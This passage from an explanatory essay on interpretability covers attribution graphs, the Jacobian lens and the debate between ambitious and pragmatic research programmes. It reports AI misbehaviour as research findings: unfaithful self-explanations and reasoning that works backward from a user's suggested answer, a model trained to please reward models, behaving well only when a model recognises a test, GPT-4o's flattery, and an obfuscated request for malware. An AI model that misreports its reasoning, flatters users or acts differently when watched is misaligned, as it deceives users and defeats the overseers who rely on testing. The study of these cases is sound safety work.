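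They studied a simpler network, in which each neuron adds a weight for *a* to a weight for *b*, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by another weight for each answer. Squaring produces the product of the two inputs' weights, so there is no mystery about multiplication. On average, a neuron's contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to

u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + …

where u, v and w are the strengths of each frequency in the neuron's three sets of weights, with the waves lined up as well as possible. If a neuron puts everything into one frequency, with strengths of 1, the sum is 1. If it divides the same total equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71 and the sum is 2 × 0.71³ = 0.71. A neuron therefore contributes most if it uses a single frequency.

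Morwani and colleagues proved that in every such network with the largest margin, each neuron uses one frequency. The theorem covers networks trained on all the questions with a particular penalty on weights. For addition modulo 113, it requires at least 448 neurons. In their experiments, trained networks came close to the predicted margin. Neurons in ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay also came close to using one frequency each, though less exactly.

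The same theorem predicts that a network will use all 56 frequencies, but our network uses five. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use far fewer frequencies if they have more than one hidden layer or learn their own number vectors, as ours does, but they don't know why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds that in two-layer networks the frequencies compete within each neuron, and their random starting strengths and positions determine which one wins. If the same is true here, our network uses frequency 14 and not 15 only because of its random starting values.

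The waves don't depend on using a transformer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them, along with the same trigonometric identities, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown in pictures.

### Which questions have answers

| Question | State of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| What does the network compute? | Settled, because a computer can check all 12,769 questions |
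| How? | Known in terms of frequencies and well supported by ablations; the details of the multiplication took later work |
| Why this output? | Known: for 50 + 80, all five waves peak together only at 17 |
| Why is it built this way? | Partly known: there are good reasons for waves and for the delay, but not for the number of frequencies |

Several things made this network unusually easy to explain. The right answer is always known, and mathematicians had long studied both modular arithmetic and Fourier transforms. Most of the structure was visible once researchers looked at the weights in terms of waves. The network also does only one thing, so they didn't have to separate one circuit from thousands of others, and they could train more copies with little compute to test their ideas. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and the two measures they used to follow the network's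 training apply only to small networks doing this task.

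## How much explanation is enough for a large language model

Unlike the modular addition network, a large language model does a huge number of tasks, and nobody could run it on every text it might receive. Researchers therefore choose a small target, such as one word of one answer, and leave most of the model unexplained. The claims they can make depend on how much their method misses and what people want to use the result for.

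### A readable stand-in

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in a joint account of the field that researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode later worked together to replicate and extend the method.

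The method begins with a *cross-layer transcoder*. An ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer kind, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) × a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ. If the original model repeats a signal across layers, one cross-layer feature can cover all the repetitions. This shortens the graphs, but it can also hide real interactions between features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not show this interaction.

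Substituting these features for the MLP layers gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models on text where the original model's top prediction was right, but with less than 80% confidence. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer test model matched the original's top prediction half the time.

A stand-in that disagrees with the original model this often can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. At each layer and token, they also add an *error term*, the difference between the original output and the transcoder's. The resulting *local replacement model* produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

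The local replacement model's match with the original model is no evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms guarantee it. Similarly, the line 2x − 1 equals x² at x = 1, but at x = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4. An attribution graph explains the local replacement model, and researchers have to experiment on the original to find out whether the graph explains it too.

### From a prompt to a graph

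Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They made the graph as follows:

1. Draw a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output.
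2. Connect the nodes. The strength of a connection is the source's activation times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections.
3. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
4. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

If a "Texas" feature receives 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error term, the researchers can account for 3 of the 3.5 units, or 86%. The graph's *completeness score* is the average of these shares across its nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. A stricter measure, the *replacement score*, is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error term. If error terms supply a fifth of the input at each step, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence in a two-step chain traces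 back to the prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61.

Pruning lowers these scores further. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Researchers usually publish an even simpler diagram with a handful of labelled groups. Ameisen and colleagues don't score those diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

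In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### Testing the graph on the original model

To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model has an intermediate step with roughly the content shown in the graph.

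Broader tests gave weaker support. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time, compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph predicted, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

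The tests on particular prompts are also lenient. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends. Their way of intervening also guarantees that some features in earlier layers will respond as the graph predicts, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

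Even so, researchers can use a partial graph to answer a question that behaviour leaves open. Lindsey and colleagues studied the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. When asked in one test for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph contained a weak path through features for the reward models' biases and a stronger one straight from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate". The answer therefore came partly from the model's aim of pleasing reward models and partly from habit. The aim mattered despite its weaker path, because suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

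### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they stress that this figure is hard to make precise. They also stress that the cases they published are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. We therefore can't treat those cases as a sample of how the model usually works.

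Some failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Researchers already understood this step, which an induction head performs. The gap is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows the model copying the letter B from the option "1945", but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

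In other cases, error terms dominate. When someone asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

A graph also omits inactive features, although their inactivity can matter most. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude invents an answer about someone, we need to know why those features are off. Researchers can find these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but they have to think of the comparison first.

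Even a failure to find features is hard to interpret. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are sometimes active at the line break, before it writes the second line. Changing those features at the line break changes the last word of the second line, while changing them at other positions has no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found these planning features in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word Claude planned.

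### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 has two main parts. One works out that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95.

The second part depends on features that act like entries in a table, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Before the nonlinearity, a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

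Interventions supported the division into parts. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, when by the same pattern the answer should end in 2, as 6 + 6 does. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

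The feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic. In one citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped the model predict the year as 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A label based only on sums would not have covered this use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from wave-like patterns in how language models represent numbers, and their results fit the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as roughly a coarse and a fine version of that method, but say the features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

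When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method is correct and would justify the answer to a teacher, but it doesn't appear to be what caused the answer. The graph for the answer contained the same two parts as before and no sign of the schoolbook procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest an origin explanation for the mismatch, which is that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add because doing so lowered the loss. Nothing required its explanation to match its method.

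### When a model's own account counts

Claude gave that account after it had answered. But reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help cause that answer, because the model reads its earlier tokens while producing later ones.

Lindsey and colleagues compared two such cases. In one, Claude had to calculate the square root of 64 on the way to an answer, and it always wrote 8, whatever answer the user suggested. In the other, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning ended at the new one.

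Both pieces of reasoning look like ordinary calculation, so a reader couldn't tell them apart by reading them. But a reader who changed the suggested answer and reran the prompts could have caught the second one without access to the model's internals. The graph also shows how the suggestion produced 0.8. It doesn't explain why Claude used the suggestion, because that depends on attention. The researchers chose an artificial example and had a good idea of what they would find.

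Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, proposes training models to describe themselves accurately. For her, a model introspects if its descriptions meet three conditions:

- *Self-consistency*: the description is true of the model's behaviour or mechanisms. A model that lets a patient's guess sway its diagnosis should report this.
- *Causality*: if training makes the model less easily swayed, its description should change too, and training it to give a different description should change its behaviour.
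- *Privileged access*: the model describes itself better than another model could with the same training, computing power and access to its inputs and outputs.

Claude's account of addition fails the first condition. The third condition is a control, like the control tasks for probes. If a second model can describe the first correctly 80% of the time by studying its answers, an 80% score for the first model's descriptions of itself is no evidence of introspection.

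Li reports early results that trained models had privileged access to three kinds of fact about their own computations, especially when training examples were scarce. She also cites work from Anthropic suggesting that models can sometimes detect inconsistencies in their internal states without being trained to. But she doubts that ordinary training will teach models to report things like their own circuits. A study by OpenAI suggests that larger models with longer written reasoning are easier to monitor. Being easy to monitor is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a reader may spot a dangerous plan in the text even if it omits much of the computation.

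This kind of training faces several obstacles. Learning to describe itself can change a model's behaviour, which makes the descriptions it learned from false. Many questions are also too easy. Anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can answer correctly without introspection. And if the training examples come from circuit searches, the model will learn whatever errors those searches make. When searches disagree, as they did in Mahale's study, it isn't clear which description a model should learn.

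A model's account of itself can therefore suggest a hypothesis, and its written reasoning may be part of the mechanism. To count either as an explanation, researchers still need a test that doesn't rely on the model's self-reports.

### Reading what a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer at the same position or a later one. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

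J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Applying J(ℓ) to an activation, followed by the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend to make the model produce across many contexts.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "Spanish" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three contexts. The average is 0.5, so the lens links this direction to the word. If a push in another direction changes the score by 1.5, −0.7 and −0.8, the average is zero, even though the effect in the first context is large.

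Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, reports that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any one layer. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired Gurnee and colleagues' work. The theory holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

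In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had the model work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence. The lens showed 9 and then 7. This readout alone doesn't establish that the model uses such content, so they tested that by swapping an activation's values along two of the directions and leaving everything else unchanged.

While the model read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello", and named the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

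The first result is partly expected, because the researchers selected directions for their effect on the model's output. The answers about the greeting and the currency are stronger evidence, since the model had to use the language to work out something else. The fluent Spanish shows that the model also represents the language elsewhere, in a form the exchange didn't affect.

Removing the strongest J-space content had a similarly selective effect. The model could still write fluently, but it did poorly on complex reasoning. In its summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The paper's wording is safer, because multi-step tasks are also harder and any damage might affect them more. An invited commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, includes a replication of some of the findings on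 a different model.

Gurnee and colleagues give a causal account at the level of concepts. It shows that the model used "Spanish" to find the currency, but not which parts of the model looked the currency up, so it omits steps that an attribution graph tries to include. However, researchers can apply it to any prompt without building a graph.

The lens can also show things that don't appear in the output. When the model read fabricated search results, "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens, although the model didn't necessarily mention them. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

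A clean reading is much less informative. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space. If the lens shows no harmful plan, the model may not have one, or it may have one that no single word stands for.

### Ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Researchers disagree about whether partial results like these are steps towards a full explanation or about as much as anyone will get. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception, because a deceptive system would behave well when watched. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would find a wide range of problems in a model before its release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems"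 by 2027, and he strongly expected the field to get there within five to ten years.

Amodei's goal is to diagnose a model's problems with a scan, which requires less than a full account of how the model works. But the people using the scan need to know how much it misses. By his estimate, Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

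In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the mechanistic aim is a mistake because a large model's behaviour is too complex to compress into an explanation that a person could grasp. Scientists who study other complex systems start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott would study models the same way, from the top down.

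Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers doubts of this kind by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on living things. This is a good answer to the worry that researchers lack access to the evidence, but it doesn't address size. Billions of weights don't fit into a short description even when researchers can see all of them. A better reply is that many useful explanations are small. Nobody needs to compress the whole model to understand why Claude wrote 0.8. The J-lens also weakens the contrast between the two camps, since it starts from concepts and ignores individual neurons, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

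Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed course in 2025. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that he thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team's statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards safe AI. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

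The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but it learned little about whether they were useful. When it later tested the practical prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, the prediction was mostly wrong.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of pragmatic interpretability. The tests had found no misbehaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This simple method worked better than more complex ones, and it showed that the earlier result of zero was misleading without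 anyone having to explain how the model recognises tests. The rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, because subtracting the direction may have changed other things too.

Critics of the pragmatic programme object that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a measurable benefit. If every project must soon beat a simple baseline, researchers will keep whatever beats it, even if it adds nothing to understanding. It is also hard to choose a proxy task for a danger that models don't yet pose. The DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven exploration if researchers limit the time and finish with a proxy task, and it doesn't want all ambitious work to stop. That policy is reasonable for one team, but a whole field that followed it might neglect theories that take longer to develop.

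Potts defends such theories. He also argues that studying networks has already led to better networks, citing examples such as induction heads, which inspired better designs for other kinds of model. But he counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. It would be surprising if interpretability, defined so broadly, had never helped, so we learn little from his argument about the value of tracing circuits in particular.

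Potts concedes most of the sceptics' point on safety. In 2025, GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

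*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review, divides the field into six programmes: the ambitious, the pragmatic, and research on how models develop during training, on the causes of behaviour across time, on introspection, and on automating the work. The review treats mechanistic interpretability as one of many methods for making AI safe, and warns that a partial or wrong explanation can create false confidence.

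### Matching the explanation to its use

Much of this dispute is about which use of an explanation matters most. Each use needs a different explanation, and for some uses a partial one is enough.

| Use | Explanation needed | What researchers can offer for a large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | A causal account of the rule the model follows and of when the rule stops applying | Predictions for close variants of the prompts they studied |
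| Debugging an error | A causal account of that output in contrast to the correct one, plus an origin explanation to stop the error recurring | A partial attribution graph for some prompts, or a list of concepts the model was using |
| Assurance that something never happens | An account that covers every input in the range and limits what the unexplained parts can do | Nothing yet, since compact proofs work only for small networks |
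| Scientific understanding | A causal account that holds across prompts and models, with functional and origin explanations | Separate findings, such as the two-part method of addition |

An explanation helps with prediction only if it does better than observing the model. If new inputs resemble ones already tested, the earlier results may be enough. An explanation adds most when it leads to a new test, as it did with CLIP's labels.

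Debugging tolerates flawed explanations better than other uses do, because an engineer can change the part that an explanation identifies as the cause and see whether the error disappears. A graph that omits half the computation may still identify the right part. The engineer may also fix the error without a graph, as happened with GPT-4o.

Assurance requires a more complete explanation than the other uses do. If error terms supply a fifth of the influence in a graph, they might reverse the answer on an input that nobody has tried, so a completeness score of 0.80 doesn't mean the model is 80% safe. The scan that Amodei proposes would give less than assurance, but it could still be valuable if developers knew how often it misses a problem. Researchers can estimate that rate by planting problems and counting how many the scan misses, although problems that arise by accident may be harder to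 find.
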